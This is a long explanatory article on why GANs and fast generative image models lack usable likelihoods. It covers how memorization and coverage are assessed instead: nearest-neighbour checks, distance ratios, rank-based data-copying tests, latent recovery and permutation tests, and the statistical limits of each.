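# Evaluating generative image models without likelihoods: what nearest-neighbour checks, latent interpolation and latent directions can and cannot show

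## Why can a GAN not be scored by likelihood, and what was used instead?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn from a collection of images how to produce new images of the same sort. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and for some years GANs made the most convincing artificial photographs. Statistical models are usually scored by the probability they give to data outside their training set. A GAN produces images without assigning probabilities to them, so researchers had to find other ways to evaluate it.

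The example throughout is a face generator trained on CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities.

### How the two networks learn

The generator is the network that makes the faces. Its input is a latent vector, or seed, which is a list of perhaps 100 or 512 random numbers drawn afresh for each picture from a simple distribution such as the bell curve. The generator turns these numbers into pixel values by fixed arithmetic, so the same seed always gives the same face. The set of all possible seeds is the latent space. The other network, the discriminator, takes an image and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is a real photograph.

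Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The program draws a batch of photographs and a batch of seeds, runs the seeds through the generator, and adjusts the discriminator so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the generated faces. Then it draws new seeds and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's output on the generated faces rises. The photographs influence the generator only through the discriminator, which passes back a signal about how each pixel would have to change for the face to score as more real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does.

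In symbols, with x for a photograph, z for a seed, G for the generator and D for the discriminator, the two networks contend over the quantity

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for the average. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. (In practice the generator usually maximizes log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same goal and gives a stronger signal early on, when the discriminator rejects everything.) For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the target distribution of real images and q the generated distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against this ideal discriminator the generator's loss has a single minimum, −log 4, and that the generator reaches it only when q equals p.

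The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks have a fixed size and are trained for a limited time on a finite set of photographs. The theorem therefore establishes the goal of training but does not show how close any particular GAN has come to it.

Learning the distribution of faces is also more demanding than making good pictures. The generator must produce every kind of face in the target distribution, about as often as it occurs there. If one photograph in fifteen shows a man with a beard, about one generated image in fifteen should too. Narrower categories, such as bearded men in profile, should also appear about as often as they do in the photographs. A generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would have learned almost nothing about the distribution.

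### Why the likelihood is missing

A model that supplies probabilities can be tested on photographs set aside before training. The test averages the logarithms of the probability densities that the trained model gives to these photographs. (Pixel values vary more or less continuously, so the model gives a density, meaning probability per unit of volume in the space of images.) The resulting log-likelihood heavily penalizes omissions. A face model that left out people with glasses, for example, would do very badly on held-out photographs of people with glasses. Maximizing log-likelihood amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) points out that the penalty in this divergence grows without limit where real images are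 common and the model's density approaches zero. Generating fake-looking images carries almost no penalty.

Several families of model allow this calculation. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, sorts them by how they come by the number:

- An autoregressive model generates an image one value at a time, each conditional on the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of the conditional probabilities. The figure is exact, but generation is slow.
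- An invertible model, also called a normalizing flow, can run backwards. For a given photograph x one recovers the latent vector g⁻¹(x), looks up its density, and corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space at that point: p(x) = p_z(g⁻¹(x)) · |det(∂g⁻¹(x)/∂x)|. This figure is exact too. The price is that the latent vector must hold as many numbers as the image.
- A variational autoencoder trains a further network, the encoder, to infer which latent vectors could have produced a given image. The result is a lower bound, a value that the true log-likelihood cannot fall below.

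A GAN provides no formula for an image's likelihood, and its outputs may not have a usable density. A toy generator that turns one number into two illustrates the problem. As the input varies, the output traces a curve on a plane. The density is zero off the curve and infinite on it, because the curve has no area but carries all the probability.

The face generator has the same problem to a greater degree. The progressive GAN of 2018, a well-known generator of high-resolution images, takes in 512 numbers and puts out roughly 3 million (Shannon, 2020, *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*), so its possible outputs form a very thin sheet in the space of all images. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that ordinary networks cannot crumple such a sheet until it fills the space, as some mathematical curves fill a plane. If the layers consist of linear maps with shifts and the usual simple nonlinearities,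 the outputs lie in a countable union of surfaces whose dimension is no greater than that of the latent space. When the latent space has fewer dimensions than the image, such a set has volume zero. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) notes the same consequence as in the toy case, that the density at any particular image can be infinite or exactly zero.

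A held-out photograph will practically never lie exactly on the sheet of images the generator can produce. Shannon argues that sensor noise spreads real images a little in every direction, so the generator gives a natural image a density of zero with probability 1. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such photograph makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity. This happens to good and bad generators alike. Arjovsky and Bottou show that, under mild conditions, the divergence is infinite even when the real and generated images lie arbitrarily close together. A generator whose faces differed from real ones by only an imperceptible shade of grey would get the same score as one that produced static.

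Shannon recommends giving a GAN a density by adding random noise inside the generator and to its output, which spreads some probability over every possible image. In their first experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues similarly placed a small Gaussian blur around each generated sample, then measured the density of test images under the blurred collection. They warned that this method has high variance and works poorly in high dimensions, but called it the best available to their knowledge. Wu and colleagues later found a much better estimator based on sampling, though it also assumes a layer of noise.

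### Four ways for a face generator to fail

Wu and colleagues observe that the lack of a likelihood makes it hard to answer basic questions, such as whether the network is memorizing its training examples or missing important parts of the data. These are two of four separate faults the face generator might have.

It can produce unrealistic images: eyes at different heights, hair that dissolves into the wall. Anyone who looks will notice.

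A GAN trained on CelebA can copy its training photographs, perhaps shifting them by a few pixels or recolouring them slightly. This is called data-copying, or memorization, and a page of such samples looks perfect.

A generator can also produce too little variety, a fault known as mode collapse. Suppose a generator can produce only 50,000 faces, all equally likely and none of them in CelebA. Only about one in 25 sheets of 64 samples would contain a repeat, so a person looking at a single sheet would probably see 64 different, convincing, original faces.

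Finally, the generator can leave out whole kinds of face or get their frequencies wrong. For example, it may produce no faces with glasses, or nine in ten of its faces may smile when only half of those in the photographs do. Leaving out a kind of face is called mode dropping, where a "mode" is a region of image space in which real images are common. Each picture may still be faultless, because the error is in the proportions.

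Memorization and low coverage both suggest that a generator has not learned much, but they are separate problems. A generator that replayed all of CelebA's roughly 200,000 images would copy everything, yet it would produce four times as many distinct faces as the imaginary generator with 50,000, which copies nothing. Arora and Zhang (2017) make the same distinction in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* They point out that the generated distribution can have a small support even when all its samples are disjoint from the training set. They also note that hair, features, complexion, expression, pose and lighting can vary in any combination, so the number of possible face images approaches infinity. Both 50,000 and 200,000 are very small by comparison.

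Human judges are good at catching unrealistic images but much weaker at assessing diversity. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, notes that ranking models by how well their images fool people may favour models that concentrate on a limited part of the data. Borji's 2021 update, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures: New Developments*, adds that manual inspection can directly assess image quality but is limited in assessing diversity.

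### The three substitute tests

What researchers did instead, according to Arora and Zhang, was to probe GANs with a handful of qualitative tests. Three of them became standard.

The nearest-neighbour check compares each generated face with the most similar images in the training set, and tests only whether the model has copied its training data. In the first GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues showed the nearest training examples in a column beside the samples, and explained in the caption that this was to demonstrate that the model had not memorized the training set.

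Latent interpolation takes two seeds that each produce a realistic face and examines the images generated from seeds along the straight line between them. The first GAN paper also does this with handwritten digits. The reasoning is that a generator that had only stored photographs would not produce sensible images from the seeds in between. Arora and Zhang write that if the intermediate faces are both reasonable and original, this may be evidence that the generated distribution contains many novel images. The test also checks for memorization, though people draw a somewhat broader conclusion from it.

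To find latent directions, researchers look for changes to the seed that predictably change the picture, such as by adding facial hair or turning the head. A generator with a direction for beards, unlike a look-up table of photographs, appears to have learned something about beards in general. Arora and Zhang do not describe a specific failure of this test. They group it with the other tests, which they say "were usually designed to rule out" the most obvious failure, that the GAN has simply memorized its training data.

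None of the three methods was designed to count distinct faces or detect which ones never appear. The generator with 50,000 invented people would easily pass the nearest-neighbour check. Borji's catalogue lists nearest neighbours as a way to detect overfitting. It covers mode dropping and collapse in a separate entry, where the test needs datasets whose modes are known in advance. Arora and Zhang proposed testing variety by how soon near-duplicates appear in a random sample.

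### Where the tests survive

Diffusion and flow models have since overtaken GANs. They start with an image of pure random noise, which serves as the latent vector, and turn it into a picture over many steps. They have a likelihood in principle, but computing it takes a prohibitive number of network evaluations, according to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), and most of the accelerated versions, which generate in a few steps, lose it altogether. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) explains that one family of these fast models loses it because the one-pass network is not guaranteed to be invertible. Both papers propose ways to train a fast model that also outputs a likelihood. Without such an addition, the fast generators of 2026 have roughly the same scoring problem as the GANs of 2014.

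The older tests are also used on diffusion and flow models. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) includes a nearest-neighbour check on a diffusion model of faces, with five source images and five measures of similarity. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) automates the nearest-neighbour search for a flow model and flags fewer than 0.05% of samples as possible copies. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) and *Spatially-Grounded Flow Matching* (2026) both interpolate between two noise samples to show that the latent space is well behaved. *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025) makes better use of interpolation by exposing a fault in an ordinary flow model of faces, whose output jumped between images close to its training samples instead of changing smoothly. Latent directions have transferred least well. *Versatile Transition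 Generation with Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2025) contrasts the structured latent space of GANs with the noise space of diffusion models, which does not explicitly encode what is in the picture.

Copying and coverage are still sometimes confused. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) present a one-step generator that is neither a GAN nor a diffusion model. They compare its samples with the nearest training images and separately report recall, a score meant to measure how much of the real data the generator covers. They then cite both results, along with some two-dimensional toy examples, as support for good mode coverage. The recall score and toy examples are relevant to that claim, but the memorization check is not, because a generator can produce samples that differ clearly from every training image and still miss most of the target distribution.

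## What does it show when a generated image differs from its nearest training image?

The nearest-neighbour check is usually a figure that pairs each generated face with its closest training photograph. If every pair shows two clearly different people, researchers conclude that the generator did not copy. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) describes this check as the most common way to detect memorization.

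For the CelebA generator, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random seeds and run them through the generator.
2. Choose a distance, meaning a number that is small when two images are alike. The traditional choice is Euclidean distance: subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
3. For each generated face, compute the distance to every training photograph and keep the photograph with the smallest one.
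4. Print the pairs side by side and compare them by eye.

Papers differ in which generated samples they check and which images they search for neighbours. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018), which presents a way to discard a GAN's weaker outputs, shows neighbours only for "a few visually-realistic" samples. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) also searches mirror images of the training photographs. Its model was trained on randomly flipped photographs, so it could have memorized a flipped one.

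### How a shift of two pixels hides a copy

In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) tested whether Euclidean distance can find the source of an image known to be a copy. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They cropped each of the 50,000 training images to its top-left 28 by 28 pixels and used these crops as the collection to search. To make four sets of query images, they shifted the crop window down and to the right by one, two, three and four pixels in each direction.

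A query shifted by two pixels still shares 86% of its area with the original crop, and a person can hardly see the difference. But in the examples that Theis and colleagues print, this shift was enough to make a different training image the nearest neighbour. They add that such a switch is more likely in a larger collection, since more images could be closer to the shifted query.

Euclidean distance compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position. If a 28 by 28 picture of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, alternating between black (0) and white (1), shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches colour. All 784 squared differences equal 1, so the distance between the original and the shifted copy is √784 = 28. A plain grey picture with the value 0.5 differs from the stripes by 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance from them is 14, half that of the shifted copy. The effect is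 less extreme in photographs, but hair, eyelashes and the outline of a face contain many sharp edges, where a small shift puts light pixels in place of dark ones.

A generator that stored every CelebA photograph and shifted each one slightly before output could pass a nearest-neighbour check based on pixels. Theis and colleagues call this method "unfit to detect any but the starkest forms of overfitting".

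### Comparing features instead of pixels

Their suggested remedies are to use a distance closer to human perception and to show several neighbours for each sample. The usual way to do the former is to pass both images through a network that someone has already trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, and to compare the resulting feature vectors. If f(x) is the feature vector of image x, a common distance is

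1 − f(x)·f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖),

which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. A network that recognises a face in one position will usually recognise it two pixels further along, so its features change little under shifts, crops and slight changes of colour.

The same tolerance can also hide copying, because a classifier's features may discard the details that separate a copy of one photograph from a new picture of a similar subject. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) compares features of handwritten digits and acknowledges that this check could miss rare copies if they resemble unseen digits as closely as they resemble training digits. The researchers therefore also scanned for pixel-level duplicates and found none.

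The choice of distance can greatly change which generated images are flagged as possible copies. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024), the researchers generated 50,000 images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 from a diffusion model. They ranked the images by two distances, one based on a network built for copy detection and the other on a calibrated version of Euclidean distance. They took the closest matches from each ranking, 250 for the GAN and 300 for the diffusion model. Combining the two lists gave just under 500 different images for the GAN and just under 600 for the diffusion model, so the two rankings had almost no candidates in common. The researchers then sorted the candidates by eye into exact copies, looser reconstructions and images that were not memorized. They would probably have missed many of the copies if they had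 used only one distance.

### How many samples would reveal a copy?

Even a perfect distance measure can find copies only among the images that someone checks. Suppose that 1% of the face generator's outputs are copies of training images, and that a figure shows 20 outputs drawn at random. The chance that the figure contains no copies is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Share of outputs that are copies | Chance that 20 random samples contain none | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one copy |
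|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a search for copied training images among 100,000 samples from each of four diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The search compared images first by pixels and then by features, and found between 426 and 530 copied pairs per model, or roughly 0.5%. At that rate, a figure with 20 randomly drawn samples would show no copy about nine times out of ten. If the researchers pick the samples they print, as in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, the figure gives no reliable estimate of the rate.

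In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) warn that a small selection of samples without close neighbours in the training set does not rule out strong memorization elsewhere. In the supplement, they describe finding training images by chance in the sample figures of two earlier papers. They had noticed that certain pictures of cars occur several times in CIFAR-10 with slight variations, and then recognised them among the published samples. One of the pictures appears twice in a single figure of the 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel that helped to establish diffusion models.

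Averaging over a large sample does not solve the problem either, because a few copies barely move an average. Deng and colleagues compared samples from their one-step generator with all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured similarity with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The samples had an average similarity of 0.850 to the nearest training image, against 0.890 for real photographs outside the training set. The researchers conclude that the generator is firmly in the non-memorizing regime. But if 1% of the samples were exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and the rest averaged 0.850, the overall average would be only 0.8515. About 27% of the samples would have to be exact copies before it reached 0.890. The comparison therefore rules out wholesale copying, but not a copy rate of 1% or even 10%.

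### Rules for counting matches automatically

A program can compare 100,000 samples with a whole training set, but it needs a rule for what counts as a match. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked an invertible model by counting the samples that lay within a distance of 10 of some training image in feature space. This flagged 36% of the generated animal faces and 6.5% of the generated ImageNet pictures. When the researchers looked at the close pairs, they found the same pose and lighting but different animals, and they describe the count as a conservative proxy for memorization. The count is also very sensitive to the threshold. For the animal faces, the median distance to the nearest training image was 11.01, so a threshold just over 11 would have flagged 50% of them.

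A threshold that suits one training set may not suit another, because the training image nearest to any given image tends to get closer as the set grows. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) points out that this effect can make samples seem suspiciously close to a large training set even when the model generalizes well.

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) count a sample as a copy if its distance from a training image is no more than a quarter of the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. They checked 500 samples from each of several small diffusion models trained on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. The model trained on 100 images produced 483 copies, the one trained on 500 produced 103, and two models trained on 1,000 produced 2 and 6. Training on 1,000 images for three times as long raised the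 count to 24. They found no copies from models trained on 2,000 or more images. But for the models trained on 5,000 and 50,000 images, they searched only 2,000 of the training images, so they would have missed any copies of the others.

Majhi and Bagchi object that most published copy rates rely on thresholds with no reference for how a model that does not copy would score. *TraceDiffusion* provides one such reference by calibrating its cut-off on held-out images, so that about 5% of these real photographs exceed it.

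Many recent papers instead use the ratio d₁/d₂, where d₁ is the distance from a sample to its nearest training image and d₂ is the distance to the second nearest. A copy should be much closer to its source than to any other training image, so a small ratio suggests copying. Both distances shrink as the training set becomes denser, so the ratio needs less adjustment than a fixed distance threshold. Like several earlier papers, *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) counts a sample as memorized when d₁/d₂ is below 1/3, which does not require an exact match.

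The cut-off varies here too. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) requires d₁² ≤ c·d₂² for some chosen c between 0 and 1. If c were 1/3, this rule would accept d₁/d₂ ratios up to 0.58, far more lenient than the rule in *Early Signatures*. Other versions replace the distance to the second neighbour with an average over several neighbours. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that memorization "has no unique operational definition". For models trained on cars and deer, it looks for the second neighbour only within the same class, since the second-nearest image to a generated car may be a deer.

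### How duplicates in the training set defeat the ratio

The ratio test assumes that the training set contains only one version of each picture. Suppose a generator trained on CelebA reproduces a training photograph almost perfectly, at a distance of 2, and the next nearest photograph is at a distance of 40. The ratio is 0.05, so the test flags the sample at any of the usual cut-offs. If CelebA also contains a slightly cropped version of that photograph, at a distance of 3 from the sample, the ratio rises to 0.67 and the same sample passes.

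Common datasets contain such pairs. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in their training sets. Duplicates also occur within training sets. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an ImageNet test photograph of two dogs playing. Its ten nearest training images all show the same two dogs, and some of those images are exact duplicates of each other.

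Repeated pictures are also the ones that a model is most likely to memorize, because they appear more often in training. The ratio test is therefore weakest where copying is most probable. *Smoothing the Score Function* reports that the ratio was indistinguishable across its different models on CIFAR-10, so it used the two-stage search instead. Two of the copied pictures that this search found occurred more than 50 times in the training set.

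One solution is to remove duplicates before the search. In *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, the researchers first deleted ImageNet pictures that lay within a set distance of another picture, then flagged any sample for which d₂ was more than 1.82 times d₁. This rule flagged very few samples, but the researchers say that this is "not a general guarantee of non-memorization". They measured distances between the compressed codes their model works on, and they note that these distances may not reflect how similar the pictures are in content.

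### Overfitting without a close match

Theis and colleagues also argue that most overfitted models do not reproduce training images or simple transformations of them. A better distance measure or a larger sample would not help, because there is no close match to find. For example, a generator that stored 1,000 faces and always joined the upper half of one to the lower half of another, blending the seam, could produce 999,000 combinations. None would be close to a whole training photograph, but all their features would come from the same 1,000 people. Theis and colleagues point out that a model may produce only a small fraction of all plausible images, and that nobody could detect this by looking at samples, because anyone can inspect only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

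Van den Burg and Williams approach memorization from the side of the training data. They measure how much a model's probability for a photograph depends on having trained on that photograph. If D is the training set and xᵢ one photograph in it, the leave-one-out memorization score is

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ),

where P is the density averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 0 means that removing the photograph makes no difference to its density. A score of 10 means that the density is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high when the photograph is in the training set.

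Retraining a model once for every image would take far too long, so they divided the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one of the parts. They repeated this ten times with new divisions. Each image was therefore in the training data of 90 models and missing from that of 10, and the score compares its average density in the two groups. They applied the method to variational autoencoders trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one MNIST image, the log-density was about −178 when the image was left out of the training set, which would make it an extreme outlier, and −97 when it was included, which is about average for images of the same digit.

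van den Burg and Williams then compared the score with a nearest-neighbour measure. For each training photograph they divided the distance to the closest held-out photograph by the distance to the closest generated image. A result above 1 means that the generated images come nearer than real ones do, which suggests copying. On CelebA they found no strong correlation between this ratio and the memorization score, and on MNIST they again saw no clear relation. Their explanation is that the two quantities differ in kind: one measures how far the density at a point relies on a single photograph, and the other how close the samples happen to fall.

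This result shows that a lack of nearby samples is poor evidence that a model does not depend on particular photographs, but not that nearest-neighbour checks overlook visible copies. The score is a ratio of densities, and both may be tiny, so a photograph can have a high score even if the model rarely generates anything like it. Some of the mismatch may also come from the distance measure, which was Euclidean distance between pixels at half resolution. Van den Burg and Williams accept that nearest-neighbour tests may detect memorization across a whole model, but prefer their score for individual images. The score requires a density, so it cannot replace nearest-neighbour tests for a GAN. There is also no agreed value above which a score counts as high, and scores from different datasets are not necessarily comparable.

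### What a match proves

A close match is much stronger evidence of copying than the lack of one is evidence against it. If a generated face matches a CelebA photograph down to the strands of hair, shirt creases and background objects, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Very simple pictures are an exception, since two people can independently write almost the same "1". A match in feature space also needs to be confirmed by eye or by comparing pixels, as the animal faces in Khorasani and colleagues' work illustrate.

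A search for copied training images can be targeted instead of random. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes such a search on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on 160 million images. Comparing all of these images with each other pixel by pixel was computationally intractable, so the researchers used CLIP to find images with several near-identical versions in the training set. They then prompted the model with those images' captions, and it produced close copies of some of them. This shows that the model can copy training images, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

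Estimating how often a model copies its training images requires a random sample of its outputs, and finding no copies gives only an upper limit on the rate. If none of 299 randomly sampled faces matches a training image, the copy rate is probably below 1%, counting only copies that the chosen distance measure can detect.

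## Can a nearest-neighbour check be made into a statistical test?

Suppose that generated faces lie, on average, at a distance of 30 from their nearest CelebA training photographs. This average alone cannot show whether the generator is copying. If the training set is dense, a new photograph of a celebrity might also lie about 30 from its nearest neighbour, but if the set is sparse, new photographs might usually lie at 50, and 30 would look suspicious. The generator was not trained on held-out images, so their distances to the training set show how close an uncopied image falls by chance.

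A statistical test based on nearest neighbours compares the training images, a held-out set of images and a set of generated images. In *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) developed one based on ranking distances.

### Ranking generated and held-out images by distance

Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to its nearest training image. Meehan and colleagues compute d for every held-out image and every generated image, then estimate how often a generated image is the farther of the two:

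Δ_T = Pr(d(Y) > d(X)),

where Y is a random generated image and X a random real one. If the generated distribution equals the target distribution, Δ_T is 1/2. A value well below 1/2 means that generated images lie systematically closer to the training set than new real images do, which is how Meehan and colleagues define data-copying. A value well above 1/2 suggests underfitting, meaning that the generator has not learned to produce images as close to the training set as real ones are.

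To estimate Δ_T, every generated image is paired with every held-out image. The number of pairs in which the generated image is farther away is the Mann–Whitney statistic, U, and the estimate is U divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose three held-out faces have distances of 4, 6 and 9, and three generated faces have distances of 3, 5 and 7. The generated face at 3 is farther than none of the held-out faces, the one at 5 is farther than one, and the one at 7 is farther than two. U is 3 out of a possible 9, so the estimate is 1/3.

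With m generated and n held-out images, chance alone would give an average U of mn/2. The test converts the count into a number of standard deviations from this average:

Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

A strongly negative score suggests copying, and a strongly positive score suggests underfitting. If the two sets of distances came from the same distribution, a score below −5 would occur about once in 3.5 million tests.

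The score, Z_U, depends on the number of images as well as the amount of copying. An estimated Δ_T of 0.45 gives a Z_U of −3.9 with 1,000 images of each kind, and −12.2 with 10,000. Rare copies have little effect on the score. If 1% of the generated faces were exact copies and the rest behaved like new photographs, Δ_T would be 0.495. The expected score would then reach −1.64, the usual 5% threshold, only with about 18,000 images of each kind.

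A single ranking can also miss frequent copying if the generator has a different fault elsewhere. A face generator might copy its smiling portraits closely but produce distorted profiles far from every photograph, and the two faults would cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore group the training images into cells of similar images and compute Z_U separately in each cell. Their summary score, C_T, averages the cells' scores, weighted by each cell's share of the held-out images. In one variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, they found that one cell scored −8.54 and another +3.30.

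Meehan and colleagues also distinguish copying from over-representation, which means producing some kinds of image too often. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the real data form two equally common clusters. A model that reproduces one cluster's distribution perfectly and never produces the other over-represents the first without copying. A model that outputs random training images always copies but produces each kind of image about as often as it should. To detect over-representation, they use a separate test that compares the shares of generated and held-out images that fall in each cell.

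### What the ranking test found

Meehan and colleagues tested the score on known copying using a kernel density estimator, a simple model that places a small Gaussian blur around every training point and samples from the blurs. As the blur narrows, the model comes closer to reproducing its training set. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, C_T was close to zero at the best-fitting width and moved sharply away from zero for narrower or wider blurs. Several standard scores, including the Fréchet distance and precision and recall, hardly changed as the blur narrowed below that width, so they did not detect the copying. C_T was less accurate on handwritten digits, where its value for the best-fitting model indicated slight overfitting.

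The largest model Meehan and colleagues tested was BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, and they examined three of its classes: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. They had only one trained network, so they varied its truncation threshold, which sets how extreme a seed's values can be before the program redraws it. A low threshold confines the generator to its most typical images. C_T stayed well below zero until the threshold was almost at its maximum, and they concluded that BigGAN puts too much probability near its training images.

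This evidence is weaker than the results on the simpler models. Each class had only 50 held-out images, enough for just three cells. The two cells that Meehan and colleagues illustrate as examples of copying have scores of −1.46 and −1.00, and chance alone would produce a score below −1.46 about 7% of the time.

### Starting from the photograph instead

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, reversed the search. They start with a real photograph and look for the closest image that the generator can make:

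1. Draw a random seed z and generate the image G(z).
2. Compute the squared pixel difference between G(z) and the photograph y.
3. Adjust the seed to reduce the difference, leaving the generator unchanged, and repeat for about 50 steps.
4. Record the difference that remains, which is the recovery error.

A generator that has memorized its training photographs should reconstruct them more accurately than held-out ones. Webster and colleagues summarise each set by its median recovery error (MRE) and compute the relative gap between the two:

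MRE gap = (MRE of held-out images − MRE of training images) / MRE of held-out images.

A gap near 0 means the generator reconstructs both sets equally well, while a gap near 1 means its errors on training images are tiny compared with those on the other set. They also apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distributions of errors. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of errors came from the same distribution.

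They trained three pure GANs on 26,000 face photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. For comparison, they trained two models whose objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the training images. One, generative latent optimization (GLO), has no discriminator. It assigns each photograph a fixed random seed and trains the generator to reproduce the photograph from that seed. The other, AEGAN, combines a discriminator with an encoder that converts photographs into latent vectors. The table gives the MRE gap for each size of training set.

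| Model | 128 images | 1,024 images | 8,192 images | 26,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97% | 76% | 18% | 4% |
| AEGAN | 90% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| DCGAN (pure GAN) | – | – | – | 2% |
| Progressive GAN (pure GAN) | – | – | – | 2% |
| MESCH (pure GAN) | – | – | – | 1% |

The p-values for the three pure GANs ranged from 0.22 to 0.94, so the test showed no sign of overfitting. Webster and colleagues also looked for memorized eyes and mouths in the progressive GAN and found no significant difference either.

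Webster and colleagues tested pure GANs only at 26,000 images because they could not train good ones on small sets. At that size the gap had also nearly vanished for GLO and AEGAN, so the table does not show that pure GANs are less prone to memorization than the other models. The results differ more clearly between small and large training sets than between types of model.

The method also depends on finding the best seed. With MESCH, recovery from a single starting point plausibly reconstructed only 68% of training images, though ten restarts raised this to 98%. For a progressive GAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, the search could not recover even the generator's own images, so Webster and colleagues left that network out. The recovery error is also uninformative for invertible generators, because, as Webster and colleagues note, they can reconstruct any image perfectly and the error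 is always zero.

A median, like an average, can hide a few copies. If a GAN had memorized 1% of its training photographs and treated the rest like new ones, the median would hardly change. To detect such a small difference at the 1% significance level that Webster and colleagues used, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need roughly 50,000 images in each set, about twice as many as their GANs were trained on.

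### The model that never saw its training set

Majhi and Bagchi show that Z_U can indicate copying where none is possible. In their toy example, each "image" is a list of ten numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. They drew 200 training images and 200 held-out images, then sampled 500 from a model that used a narrower bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1. The model never had access to the training set, yet its Z_U was −9.8, far beyond the usual threshold for copying.

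Points near the centre of a cloud tend to be close to everything in it. The model's points were on average 1.77 from the nearest training point, compared with 2.14 for the held-out points, but they were just as close to the held-out points as to the training points. Widening the model's bell curve to a standard deviation of 1.3 had the opposite effect, raising Z_U to +10.3.

A negative Z_U may therefore mean only that a generator favours typical images. Lowering BigGAN's truncation threshold has this effect, so some of its negative scores may come from typical images rather than copies.

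Majhi and Bagchi's solution is to test whether the generated images are closer to the training set than to an equally large held-out set. They measure this with a statistic such as the nearest-neighbour fraction, the share of generated images whose nearest real image is a training image. The relabelling test then works as follows:

1. Compute the statistic with the true labels, "training" and "held-out".
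2. Pool the real images, divide them at random into two new sets of the same size, and recompute the statistic as if one were the training set.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 199.
4. Count the random divisions that score at least as high as the true one, add 1, and divide by 200 to get the p-value.

If the true division scores higher than all 199 random divisions, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. When the generator has no connection to the particular images in the training set, the true division is no different from a random one, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any number of images, provided that the training and held-out images are a random split of the same collection.

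In the toy example, the test gave the concentrated model a p-value of 0.91, so it found no evidence of copying. For a model that took a fifth of its samples from the training set and added slight noise, the p-value was 0.0005. Webster and colleagues' recovery test is protected against this false alarm in the same way, because it also compares training images with held-out ones.

### Why a preference for training images is not copying

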